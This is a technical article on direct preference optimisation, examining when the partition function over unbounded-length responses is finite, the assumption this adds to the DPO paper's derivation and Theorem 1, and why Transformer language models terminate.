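# The partition function in direct preference optimisation: when it exists and what must be assumed about response length

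## Background: choosing whole responses by reward

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between pairs of responses, so that it favours the kind of response that people, or another model acting as judge, prefer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first fits a model of people's preferences and then trains the language model by trial and error to score well on it. Developers still use DPO. For example, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open Japanese models whose final training had two stages, imitation of good answers and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning.

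Direct preference optimisation is based on a formula for the policy that best trades off reward against distance from a starting model. The formula divides by the partition function, which is a sum over every response the model could give. If responses can be arbitrarily long, this sum has infinitely many terms and can be infinite, in which case the formula does not define a policy.

### Tokens and the probability of a response

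A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The vocabulary of LLM-jp-4 has 196,608 entries. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given a prompt x and the tokens it has written so far. A special stop token (EOS in most papers, for "end of sequence") ends the response. A response y is a finite string of tokens followed by the stop token, and its length |y| is the number of tokens before the stop token.

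The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, write the product with its last factor explicit. For a response of n tokens it is

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) · π(y₂|x, y₁) · … · π(yₙ|x, y₁…yₙ₋₁) · π(EOS|x, y₁…yₙ)

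Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Japan. The model gives "Tokyo" probability 0.7 as the first token, and after "Tokyo" it gives the stop token probability 0.8. The complete response "Tokyo" then has probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, while 0.7 is the probability that the response begins with "Tokyo", whatever follows. Training software adds the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities, because a product of thousands of small numbers becomes too small for a computer to store.

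A policy, a term from reinforcement learning, assigns a probability to every response for each prompt. A model's next-token probabilities define a proper policy only if the model eventually stops with probability 1, which has to be checked separately.

Let V be the number of tokens other than the stop token. Each of n positions can hold any of the V tokens, so there are Vⁿ responses of length n. With a vocabulary the size of LLM-jp-4's, there are about 39 billion responses of length two and 7.6 × 10¹⁵ of length three. Most of them are gibberish, but a model will typically give each one some positive probability. Since there is no largest n, there are infinitely many responses, even though each one is finite. An endless stream of tokens is not a response under this definition, because it never reaches a stop token.

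### Rewards and the Bradley-Terry model

A reward r(x,y) is a number that scores response y to prompt x. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that, in early experiments, labellers asked for an absolute score struggled to make consistent fine distinctions, and that comparisons were almost as useful for training. The researchers therefore showed labellers four candidate texts and asked them to pick the best.

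To get from comparisons back to numbers, one needs a model of how rewards produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and has close relatives in the rating systems of chess. It sets the probability that someone prefers y₁ to y₂ at

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. The model leaves room for disagreement, which real labelling needs: on four-way comparisons of sentiment and of summaries, Ziegler and colleagues agreed even among themselves only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

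The formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference probability. We therefore cannot infer the absolute level of reward for a prompt from comparisons, and DPO makes use of this limitation.

The judge can be a language model instead of a person. For LLM-jp-4, Liu and colleagues sampled four responses to each prompt and had another language model score them. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores was large enough, they paired the highest-scoring response as preferred with the lowest-scoring one as rejected.

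### Reward minus a penalty

A policy that chased reward alone would put all its probability on the top-scoring response, and the top scorer under an imperfect reward is often nonsense that happens to fool the scoring. The standard remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it stood when preference training began. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected log-ratio of the two distributions, averaged under the policy:

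KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. It becomes large when the policy favours responses that the reference model hardly ever gives. For each prompt, training then seeks the policy that maximises

E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the expectation is over responses from the policy and β, a positive number, sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, and it keeps the policy in the region where the learned reward is still valid. In their writing tasks it also did part of the job of defining the task, since they asked labellers to judge style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

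Suppose, for example, that the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?", the reference model has three possible responses (two words, a sentence or a paragraph), and β = 1. Under the optimal policy, whose formula is derived in the next section, the probability of each response is its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by the sum of these products over all three responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | Optimal probability |
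|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two words | 0.6 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.28 |
| A sentence | 0.3 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.38 |
| A paragraph | 0.1 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.739 | 0.34 |

The products sum to the partition function, Z(x) = 0.600 + 0.815 + 0.739 = 2.154. Dividing each product by 2.154 gives the last column, which sums to one. The paragraph has the highest reward, but the sentence has the highest final probability because the reference model produces a sentence three times as often as a paragraph.

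This policy has a higher objective than the two obvious alternatives. Staying with the reference model gives an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so the objective is 0.5. Always giving the paragraph gives a reward of 2 but a penalty of log(1/0.1) = 2.303, so the objective is −0.303. The policy in the table has an average reward of 1.064 and a penalty of 0.297, so its objective is about 0.77.

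A weaker penalty gives reward more weight. At β = 0.5, the value that Liu and colleagues chose for LLM-jp-4, the three products become 0.600, 2.217 and 5.460. Z(x) rises to 8.28, and the optimal probabilities are 0.07, 0.27 and 0.66.

Z(x) is finite here because it is a sum of three finite numbers. The same holds for any finite list of responses, however long.

### One choice or many

The example treats the whole response to a prompt as a single decision. In reinforcement learning, this is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The prompt is the context, each complete response is an arm, and the reward arrives once, after the arm is pulled. The DPO derivation takes place entirely in this setting. Language is an unusual case because there are infinitely many arms unless something limits response length.

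The alternative is to treat each token as an action. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus all tokens so far. An action appends one token, and the episode ends at the stop token. They point out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback mixes the two settings awkwardly, because the learned reward scores whole responses, as in a bandit, while the optimiser works token by token and receives that reward only at the end. They also rederive DPO in the token-by-token setting. This does not remove the infinity. The sum that normalises the policy at each step has only one term for each token in the vocabulary, but each term contains the value of everything that could follow, and without a length limit there is no last step from which to work backwards. The rest of this account keeps to the bandit setting, where the difficulty appears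 in a single sum.

The problem of an infinite sum over responses did not arise in the early work on language models. Ziegler and colleagues defined the possible outputs as strings of one fixed length. In their style tasks, the model wrote exactly 24 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, which allows roughly 10¹¹³ continuations. That is too many terms to add up one by one, but their sum is certainly finite.

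### The DPO loss

DPO trains on triples: a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). Its loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

L(π_θ) = −E[ log σ( β log (π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log (π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ) ]

where π_θ is the policy in training and the average runs over the dataset. This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) in the place of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues, in the DPO paper, call that quantity the implicit reward.

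At the start of training the policy usually equals the reference model, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is log 2, or 0.693. Suppose training then doubles the probability of y_w and halves that of y_l. With β = 0.5, the argument of σ becomes 0.5 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.693. The modelled chance that y_w wins rises from one half to two thirds, and the loss on that pair falls to 0.405.

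The partition function Z(x) does not appear in the loss, so a program can compute the loss from two responses and two models whether or not Z(x) is finite. Z(x) matters for justifying the loss, that is, for arguing that a policy with a low loss is also the best policy for some reward under the penalised objective.

### The question about response length

Rafailov and colleagues derive the optimal policy in Appendix A.1 of the DPO paper. They define Z(x) as a sum over y, without stating which responses y ranges over, and call the resulting π* "a valid probability distribution" because its values are non-negative and sum to one. The values sum to one only if Z(x) is finite, since π* is defined by dividing by Z(x).

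Sadhika Malladi pointed out this gap in a July 2024 blog post, *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, writing that the appendix "glosses over" the possibility that the partition function does not exist unless one bounds the length of responses or assumes that reward decays with length. Malladi makes the remark in a single sentence of a post that argues for dividing log-probabilities by length, and gives no proof. A small example confirms it. Suppose a reference model's response has length n with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. These probabilities sum to one, so the model always stops. Let the reward be one point per token and let β = 1. The responses of length n then contribute (1/2ⁿ) × exp(n) = (e/2)ⁿ to the partition function, which is 1.36 for length one, 1.85 for two and 2.51 for three. The contributions keep growing, so Z(x) is infinite.

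Malladi's post also discusses a related problem, in which a model places some of its probability on infinitely long strings, so the probabilities of its finite responses sum to less than one. The example does not have this problem. A reference model that always stops can still have an infinite partition function, so the two conditions need separate checks.

Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which a sequence exceeded 64K tokens, to fit the context length of their models. This filter limits which responses the loss compares, but it does not by itself determine which responses the sum in Z(x) includes. For that, one has to specify what counts as a possible response.

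Some later authors state the assumption explicitly. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) rederive the same formula for complete responses in an appendix to *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*. They assume that the partition function, expectations and divergences are finite, and that the policies and the reference model give positive probability to the same responses. They do not say which rewards or reference models meet these conditions.

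## Deriving the optimal policy and marking where a finite sum is needed

Appendix A.1 of the DPO paper derives the optimal policy in a few lines of algebra, and the algebra holds if the partition function is finite. Rafailov and colleagues let the policy be any distribution at all, whether or not a neural network could express it. The policy's behaviour on one prompt then has no bearing on its behaviour on another, so the problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt. For a fixed prompt, drop x from the notation and write the objective as

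J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses sampled from π. As in the DPO paper, the reference model gives every response a positive probability.

### Appendix A.1 line by line

The KL divergence is itself an average under π, so Rafailov and colleagues begin by merging it with the reward:

J(π) = E_π[ r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) ]

This is safe unless the expected reward and the KL divergence are both infinite. In that case the original objective is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, while the merged average may still have a value. This difference matters in a borderline case below.

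Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation:

minimise E_π[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ]

Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), it can move into the denominator of the fraction, next to π_ref(y). The bracket becomes the log-ratio of π(y) to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). This looks like the log-ratio in a KL divergence, except that the numbers in the denominator sum to Z instead of one. Rafailov and colleagues therefore multiply the denominator by 1/Z and subtract log Z to compensate:

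minimise E_π[ log( π(y) / ( (1/Z) π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) ) − log Z ]

This line divides by Z. If Z is finite, the line adds and subtracts the same number. If Z is infinite, 1/Z is zero, so the denominator is zero for every response and the bracket becomes ∞ − ∞.

In the next line, Rafailov and colleagues name the denominator π*(y) and **state that π* is a valid distribution**. If Z is finite, the values of π* sum to Z/Z = 1, but if Z is infinite, every π*(y) is zero, so they sum to zero and π* is not a distribution.

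With π* in place, the average of log(π(y)/π*(y)) under π is KL(π ‖ π*). Undoing the division by −β gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy now appears only in the KL term, and Gibbs' inequality finishes the argument. It states that a KL divergence between two distributions is never negative, and is zero only if they are identical. The proof is short. For any positive number u, log u ≤ u − 1, with equality only at u = 1. Put u = π*(y)/π(y) and average under π:

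−KL(π ‖ π*) = E_π[ log(π*(y)/π(y)) ] ≤ Σ_y π*(y) − 1 = 0

The last equality requires π* to sum to one, so the inequality also depends on the assumption about Z. Under that assumption, the maximum of J is β log Z, and only π* attains it.

In the sky-blue example, with β = 1, the maximum objective value is log 2.154 = 0.768. Subtracting each alternative's KL divergence to π* from this maximum gives its objective value, which is 0.768 − 0.268 = 0.5 for the reference model and 0.768 − 1.070 ≈ −0.30 for always giving the paragraph.

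Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the same identity in an appendix to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and state their assumptions explicitly. They allow any response space, including the infinite set of token sequences, but assume that the partition function is finite and that π has a finite KL divergence from the reference model. These two assumptions are enough to justify every line above for π. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here.)

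Some papers reach the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, a device for maximising under a constraint. *EXACT* (2026), a paper on fitting a model's output to individual users as it generates text, takes this route. Adding λ(Σ_y π(y) − 1) to the objective and setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) · exp(λ/β − 1)

The last factor is the same for every response, so it must equal 1/Z for the probabilities to sum to one. When Z is infinite, no λ achieves this. The proposition in *EXACT* gives the formula as the unique maximiser "for any β > 0" and places no condition on the reward. Its proof relies on strict concavity, which guarantees that there is at most one maximiser but not that one exists. The logarithm, for example, is strictly concave and increases without bound.

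### The objective has no maximum when Z is infinite

The failed derivation leaves open the possibility that another formula describes the optimal policy. The following argument shows that no optimal policy exists.

Suppose Z is infinite. Number the responses y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, which is possible because they are finite strings over a finite vocabulary. Let Z_N be the sum of π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) over the first N of them, and consider only policies that put all their probability on those N responses. For these policies every sum has at most N terms, so the derivation goes through with Z_N in place of Z:

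J(π) = β log Z_N − β KL(π ‖ π_N), where π_N(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z_N

The maximum value on this set is β log Z_N, which π_N attains. Each π_N is also a policy on the full set of responses, with probability zero on every response after y_N. As N grows, Z_N grows without bound, and so does β log Z_N. The objective therefore has no finite maximum on the full set.

In the example, there is one response of each length n, with reference probability 1/2ⁿ and reward n, and β = 1. The table gives the best policy when responses can have at most N tokens.

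| Longest response, N | Best objective, log Z_N | Average length (and reward) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 4.35 | 7.7 | 3.35 |
| 100 | 32.0 | 97.2 | 65.2 |
| 1,000 | 308 | 997 | 689 |

Each extra token earns a reward of 1 and adds log 2 ≈ 0.693 to the penalty, a net gain of 0.307. A longer response therefore always scores higher, so no length is optimal. The KL penalty grows with N, as intended, but more slowly than the reward.

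In this example, a policy that always gives the same response can also make the objective arbitrarily large, because always writing n tokens has the objective 0.307n. This does not work in general. If the reward is instead n log 2 − log n, the terms of Z are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and always writing n tokens has the objective −log n, which is never above zero. The terms still add up to infinity, however, and a policy that spreads its probability over the first million responses in proportion to 1/n has an objective of log 14.39 = 2.67. The objective grows extremely slowly as the policy covers more responses, and reaching 4 takes about 3 × 10²³ of them. An infinite partition function can therefore be hard to notice in any calculation of practical size.

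The objective can also be infinite for some policies if the reward grows fast enough. For example, if r(n) = 2ⁿ, the reference model's expected reward is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite, and its penalty is zero. An even mixture of the reference model and any single response also has an infinite objective. Infinitely many policies therefore tie for the maximum, and the objective does not determine which one to choose.

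### The Gibbs variational formula and its conditions

The link between the objective and log Z is much older than language models. It is the Gibbs variational formula, which probabilists often call the Donsker-Varadhan formula:

β log Z = sup_π { E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) }

The supremum, written sup, is the smallest value that no policy exceeds. It is a maximum only if some policy reaches it. The name "partition function" comes from statistical physics, where π* is the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and −log Z corresponds to a free energy. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the formula through control theory and reinforcement learning and concludes that work on fine-tuning language models "largely rediscovered" it.

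Published versions of the formula differ in their conditions. *The Geometry of Heterogeneous Extremes* (2026) gives it for a measurable function f whose exponential has a finite integral, which means a finite Z when f = r/β and the underlying distribution is π_ref. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control with general state space* (2007) requires f to be bounded below or above, and considers policies with a finite KL divergence from the reference. This version also covers infinite Z. A reward of one point per token is bounded below, so the formula applies and both sides are infinite, as in the table above.

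Dymetman's version fits language models most closely because it deals explicitly with countable sets. It requires Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, to be finite. It compares only policies with a finite average of |r| and a finite KL divergence from the reference. Dymetman notes that Z is automatically finite if the set is finite or the reward has an upper bound. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) makes the second assumption, that the reward is "bounded from above", and gives the log-probability that a response is safe as an example. This reward is never positive, so exp(r/β) and its average Z are at most 1.

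Another formula goes by the same name and runs in the opposite direction. It expresses the KL divergence as a supremum over functions u:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sup_u { E_π[u] − log E_ref[exp(u)] }

where E_ref is the average under the reference model. *Girsanov theory under a finite entropy condition* (2011) proves it with u ranging over bounded functions, and also over the wider class for which E_ref[exp(u)] is finite. It contains no optimal policy, and one should not cite it as proof that π* exists. It is useful for another purpose, because it bounds how much reward a policy can collect for a given KL divergence.

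In the example with one point per token, let u be half the length. Then E_ref[exp(u)] = 4.69, and the formula implies that a policy's average length is at most 2 KL(π ‖ π_ref) + 3.09. Every policy with a finite KL divergence therefore has a finite average reward and a finite objective. The supremum of the objective is infinite, but no policy attains it because no policy has an infinite objective.

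### A finite partition function with an undefined objective

A finite Z makes π* a proper distribution. It does not quite guarantee that the objective has a value at π*. Keep one response of each length with π_ref(n) = 1/2ⁿ, and choose the reward so that

exp(r(n)/β) = 2ⁿ/n², which means r(n) = β(n log 2 − 2 log n)

The terms of the partition function are 1/n², so Z = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … ≈ 1.645. Dividing each term by Z gives the optimal policy, π*(n) ≈ 0.608/n², whose probabilities sum to one.

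The expected reward under π* is β times the sum of 0.608 × (n log 2 − 2 log n)/n². The 2 log n part converges, but the n log 2 part is a multiple of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which diverges, so the expected reward is infinite. The KL divergence of π* from the reference model equals the expected reward divided by β, minus log Z, so it is also infinite. J(π*) is therefore ∞ − ∞, which is undefined, even though the formula gives π* as the optimal policy.

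Limiting the length shows how this comes about. The table takes β = 1 and gives the best policy on the first N responses.

| Longest response, N | Best objective | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.438 | 0.51 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.497 | 2.03 | 1.53 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.498 | 4.93 | 4.43 |
| No limit | 0.498, not reached | infinite | infinite |

The reward and the penalty both grow without limit, while their difference converges to log 1.645 = 0.498. The Gibbs variational formula holds, so the supremum is β log Z, but no policy with a defined objective attains it. Only π* could. *Average optimality for risk-sensitive control* and Dymetman both state, in addition to the formula, that π* attains the supremum. That further claim fails in this example because π* has infinite KL divergence and so lies outside the class of policies over which they take the supremum.

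One of two ways to deal with the exception is to define the objective as the merged average in the second line of Appendix A.1. At π* the quantity r(y) − β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) equals β log Z for every response, so its average is β log Z and π* is optimal. However, the objective then no longer separates into a reward and a penalty that one could report.

The other is to assume slightly more than a finite Z, namely that the partition function is still finite at some smaller penalty strength β′ < β. For positive r and t = 1/β′ − 1/β, the inequality t·r ≤ exp(t·r) gives

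r exp(r/β) ≤ (1/t) exp(r/β′)

The right-hand side has a finite average under the reference model, so positive rewards contribute a finite amount to the expected reward under π*. So do negative rewards, because exp(r/β) shrinks faster than |r| grows. The expected reward and the KL divergence are therefore both finite, and J(π*) = β log Z holds without qualification. Dymetman uses a similar argument to show that averages exist away from the edge of the range where Z is finite. The example is at that edge, because any smaller β makes Z infinite for the same reward.

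Similar care is normal in probability theory. *Large deviations for singularly interacting diffusions* (2020), which studies large systems of random particles, states that its normalising constant is "assumed to be finite". Its general theorem requires a bound with an exponent γ strictly greater than 1, where γ = 1 corresponds to the normalising constant itself. For language models, the borderline case matters little in practice because it needs a reward tuned to the reference model. The natural assumption is that Z is finite at the chosen β and at a slightly smaller one.

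### The cancellation in the DPO loss

DPO uses the formula for the optimal policy in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

In their proof sketch for Theorem 1, Rafailov and colleagues remark that this equation "holds for any reward function". It holds for any reward function with a finite Z. Appendix A.2 substitutes it into the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry model:

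r(y₁) − r(y₂) = [β log(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) + β log Z] − [β log(π*(y₂)/π_ref(y₂)) + β log Z]

The partition function is absent from the DPO loss because the two copies of β log Z cancel. They cancel only if log Z is finite. If Z is infinite, the right-hand side contains ∞ − ∞, and both log-ratios contain the logarithm of zero.

An infinite partition function Z does not affect the left-hand side. With a reward of one point per token, a ten-token response beats a nine-token response with probability 0.73, whatever the value of Z. The preferences are therefore still coherent, but the optimal policy that DPO uses to express them no longer exists.

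Adding a constant f to every reward for a prompt leaves preferences unchanged and multiplies Z by exp(f/β). This factor is finite and positive, so subtracting a constant, however large, cannot make an infinite Z finite. The DPO paper calls two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. For a given prompt, equivalent rewards therefore all give a finite Z or all give an infinite one. The common practice of shifting a learned reward so that its average is zero doesn't change whether Z is finite.

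### The missing assumption in Theorem 1

In Theorem 1 of the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues state that, "under mild assumptions", every equivalence class of rewards contains one that some language model π can represent as β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). Appendix A.6 gives the assumptions that the reference model assigns every response a positive probability and that β is positive. The proof subtracts β log Z from the reward, which requires a finite Z.

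A different proof would not help, because the conclusion is false without that requirement. Suppose r has an infinite Z, and suppose some shifted version of it has the required form, so that r(y) + f = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) for every y. Then:

1. Rearranging gives π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) = exp(−f/β) π(y).
2. Summing over y gives Z = exp(−f/β), which is finite, a contradiction.

The example with one point per token satisfies both stated assumptions, but the model π would have to give length n a probability proportional to (e/2)ⁿ. This rises with n, so no distribution over infinitely many lengths can have this form. Allowing a model that sometimes never stops does not help, because the second step still implies that Z is finite even when the probabilities of finite responses sum to less than one.

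Conversely, if Z is finite, then π* is a proper distribution and r − β log Z equals β log(π*/π_ref). The condition missing from Theorem 1 is therefore exactly that Z(x) is finite for every prompt. The theorem does not need the stronger assumption that the borderline example required, because in that example π* is a proper distribution and represents its reward even though its objective is undefined.

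Rafailov and colleagues observe that DPO picks from each class the reward whose partition function equals 1. The corrected theorem can be read as the condition for such a reward to exist. Subtracting β log Z produces one whenever Z is finite, but no shift can produce one from an infinite Z.

Proposition 1, in the same appendix, states that each class has a unique reward of this form. The proof takes two such rewards from one class, with models π and π′ and a shift f between them, so π′(y) = exp(f/β) π(y) for every response y. Since π and π′ each sum to one, exp(f/β) = 1 and f = 0. The proof is sound, but it shows only that a class contains at most one such reward. The proposition relies on Theorem 1 for existence, so it needs the same extra assumption. Without it, some classes contain no such reward.

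DPO's reparameterisation excludes every reward with an infinite partition function. This qualifies the DPO paper's claim that the reparameterisation "does not constrain the class of learned reward models". How much the exclusion matters depends on whether realistic rewards and reference models ever produce an infinite partition function.

### Why finite response sets avoid the problem

If the set of responses is finite, Z is always finite. Every policy has a finite expected reward, and its KL divergence from the reference model is finite because that model gives each response a positive probability. So the objective never takes the form ∞ − ∞. It has a maximum, and Theorem 1 is true as Rafailov and colleagues state it.

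In *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) ensure that the partition function is finite by assuming finite spaces of prompts and outputs before they restate the formula. Their method relies on this assumption twice, because it trains a model first for helpfulness, with reward r, and then for safety, with a second score g weighted by λ. Their main theorem gives the final policy as the helpful policy times exp(λg/β), divided by the ratio of the partition function for r + λg to the one for r alone.

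On an infinite set, one of these partition functions can be finite and the other infinite. Let the reference probability of length n be 1/2ⁿ again, with β = λ = 1, and let r and g each give half a point per token. The partition function for r alone is 4.69, so the first stage of training would have an optimal policy. The combined reward is one point per token, which makes its partition function infinite, so the second stage would have no optimal policy.

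Andrew Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, assumes finite sets of actions and rewards between 0 and 1. A lemma in that paper extends the identity from Appendix A.1 to decisions over many steps. It shows that a policy's shortfall from the optimum equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy, measured over whole trajectories. For a single decision, rewards between 0 and 1 keep Z between 1 and exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1, the default in the DPO paper. Because this bound does not depend on the number of responses, a reward with an upper limit keeps Z finite even if there are infinitely many. A finite set of responses also keeps Z finite, whatever the reward.

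## Checking that the reference model stops

The derivation of the optimal policy assumes that the reference model is a probability distribution over responses, so the model must eventually produce the stop token with probability one. Such a model is called terminating, or "tight" in most of the literature, including *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026).

A terminating model can still have an infinite partition function, as the example with one point per token showed. The partition function can also be finite for a model that sometimes runs for ever. If every response has reward zero, for instance, Z is the total reference probability of all finite responses, which is below one for such a model because the remaining probability is on endless output.

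### Three small models

Du and colleagues start with a model that has two tokens, a and b. The first token is always a. After an a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After a b, it writes b forever. The model is twice as likely to reach b as to stop before it does, so the finite responses have a total probability of 1/3. If the model could stop with probability 0.1 after each b, the total would be one.

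The zero stopping probability after b causes the loss here, but probability can be lost even when the stopping probability is positive at every step. Du and colleagues show this with a recurrent network, which carries a hidden state from token to token. Its ReLU activation function lets this state, a single number, rise by one with each token. After t tokens, the stopping probability is 1/(eᵗ + 1), which is 0.5 at the start, 0.27 after one token and 0.12 after two. It never reaches zero, but it falls so fast that the probabilities of all finite responses sum to only about 0.702.

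Replacing ReLU with a smoother function, softplus, makes the hidden state grow more slowly. The stopping probability at step t is then 1/(t + 1), and the probability of passing the first n steps without stopping is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1)

This tends to zero, so the softplus network terminates. The table gives the probability that each network is still writing.

| Chances to stop so far | ReLU network | Softplus network |
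|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.322 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 0.298 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.298 | 0.0099 |
| 1,000 | 0.298 | 0.0010 |

The softplus network stops eventually, but its average response length is infinite, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … diverges.

### The criterion for termination

Let p_t be the probability that the model stops at step t, given that it has not stopped before, averaged over everything it could have written so far. The probability of endless output is the infinite product (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…. Du and colleagues show that the model stops with probability one exactly when some p_t equals one or the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is infinite.

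Both directions have short proofs. Since 1 − p is at most exp(−p), the product is at most exp(−(p₁ + p₂ + …)), which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite and no p_t equals one, then from some step onwards the terms add up to less than one half. The model reaches that step with positive probability, and its chance of stopping from there is less than one half, so it has a positive probability of never stopping.

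The stopping probabilities sum to about 0.96 for the ReLU network and to infinity for the softplus network. In the two-token model, the stopping probability after an a is always 0.1, but p_t still shrinks towards zero because a growing share of the unfinished outputs have reached b.

Calculating p_t for a real model is usually impractical because the average covers every possible prefix. Du and colleagues therefore use a simpler test. A model terminates if its stopping probability at step t is at least f(t) after every prefix, and f(1) + f(2) + … is infinite. Some of the f(t) can be zero, so a model that can stop only at every second step, with probability 0.1 each time, still terminates.

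### Why Transformers terminate

Nearly all large language models are Transformers. Each layer of a Transformer first combines information from different positions, which is called attention, and then transforms the vector at each position separately. Theorem 5.9 of Du and colleagues states that every Transformer with a fixed number of layers terminates. The proof finds a positive number ε such that the stopping probability is at least ε after every prefix, however long:

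1. Each input vector is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. There are finitely many tokens, and the position embeddings are bounded, so all input vectors lie in one bounded region.
2. Attention produces weighted averages of vectors, with weights that sum to one. An average is never larger than the largest vector in it, no matter how many vectors there are.
3. The other parts of a layer are continuous functions that act on one position at a time. They map a closed, bounded region into another closed, bounded region.
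4. After a fixed number of layers, the final vector therefore lies in a closed, bounded region that does not depend on the length of the text.
5. The softmax function, which turns the model's final scores into probabilities, always gives the stop token a positive probability. This probability depends continuously on the final vector, so it has a positive minimum over the region. That minimum is ε.

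The sum ε + ε + ε + … is infinite, so the model terminates. A Transformer differs from the ReLU network in the second step, because the ReLU network's hidden state grows with every token.

The proof assumes a finite vocabulary, bounded position embeddings, a fixed number of layers, softmax attention, continuous activation functions and a softmax output. In their limitations section, Du and colleagues exclude models with sparse output distributions, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Many newer Transformers encode position by rotating the vectors that determine the attention weights, instead of adding a position embedding. Attention still produces weighted averages in these models, so the argument still applies.

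The theorem does not cover models that mix attention with recurrent layers, as some recent ones do. An earlier lemma by Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, assumes only a bounded final vector and a softmax output, so it applies to any network that rescales its final vector to a standard size just before the output.

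In *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, Malladi worries that a model could put a tiny probability on each of many endless strings and so lose "a huge amount of probability mass". For a Transformer that meets the assumptions above, this loss is exactly zero. Adding up the probabilities of individual endless strings cannot show this. If a model keeps choosing between two tokens with equal probability and never stops, each endless string has probability zero, but together they have probability one. The theorem instead bounds the probability that the model is still writing after n steps. Malladi's concern remains reasonable for responses that are finite but too long for anyone to generate.

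### A bound on response length

The constant ε also limits how likely long responses are. To write more than n tokens, the model must pass over the stop token at each of the first n steps, so

P(|y| > n) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

The average length is then less than 1/ε. With ε = 0.001, for example, the probability of a response longer than 10,000 tokens is at most 0.000045. This bound also helps determine whether Z is finite when reward grows with length.

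The ε we can guarantee for a real model is much smaller. Softmax exponentiates the model's scores, called logits, and divides each result by the sum of them all. Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and the stop token's logit can be 30 below all the others. The stopping probability can then be as low as e⁻³⁰/100,000, or about 10⁻¹⁸. With this ε, the bound does not fall to one half until about 7 × 10¹⁷ tokens, which would take over two million years to generate at 10,000 tokens per second. Sampling at a low temperature weakens the guarantee further, because the logits are divided by the temperature. A temperature of 0.2 turns a gap of 30 into a gap of 150, and ε falls to about 10⁻⁷⁰.

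These figures are for the worst possible prefix. After a complete answer, a trained model usually gives the stop token a high probability, so typical responses are far shorter than the bound allows.

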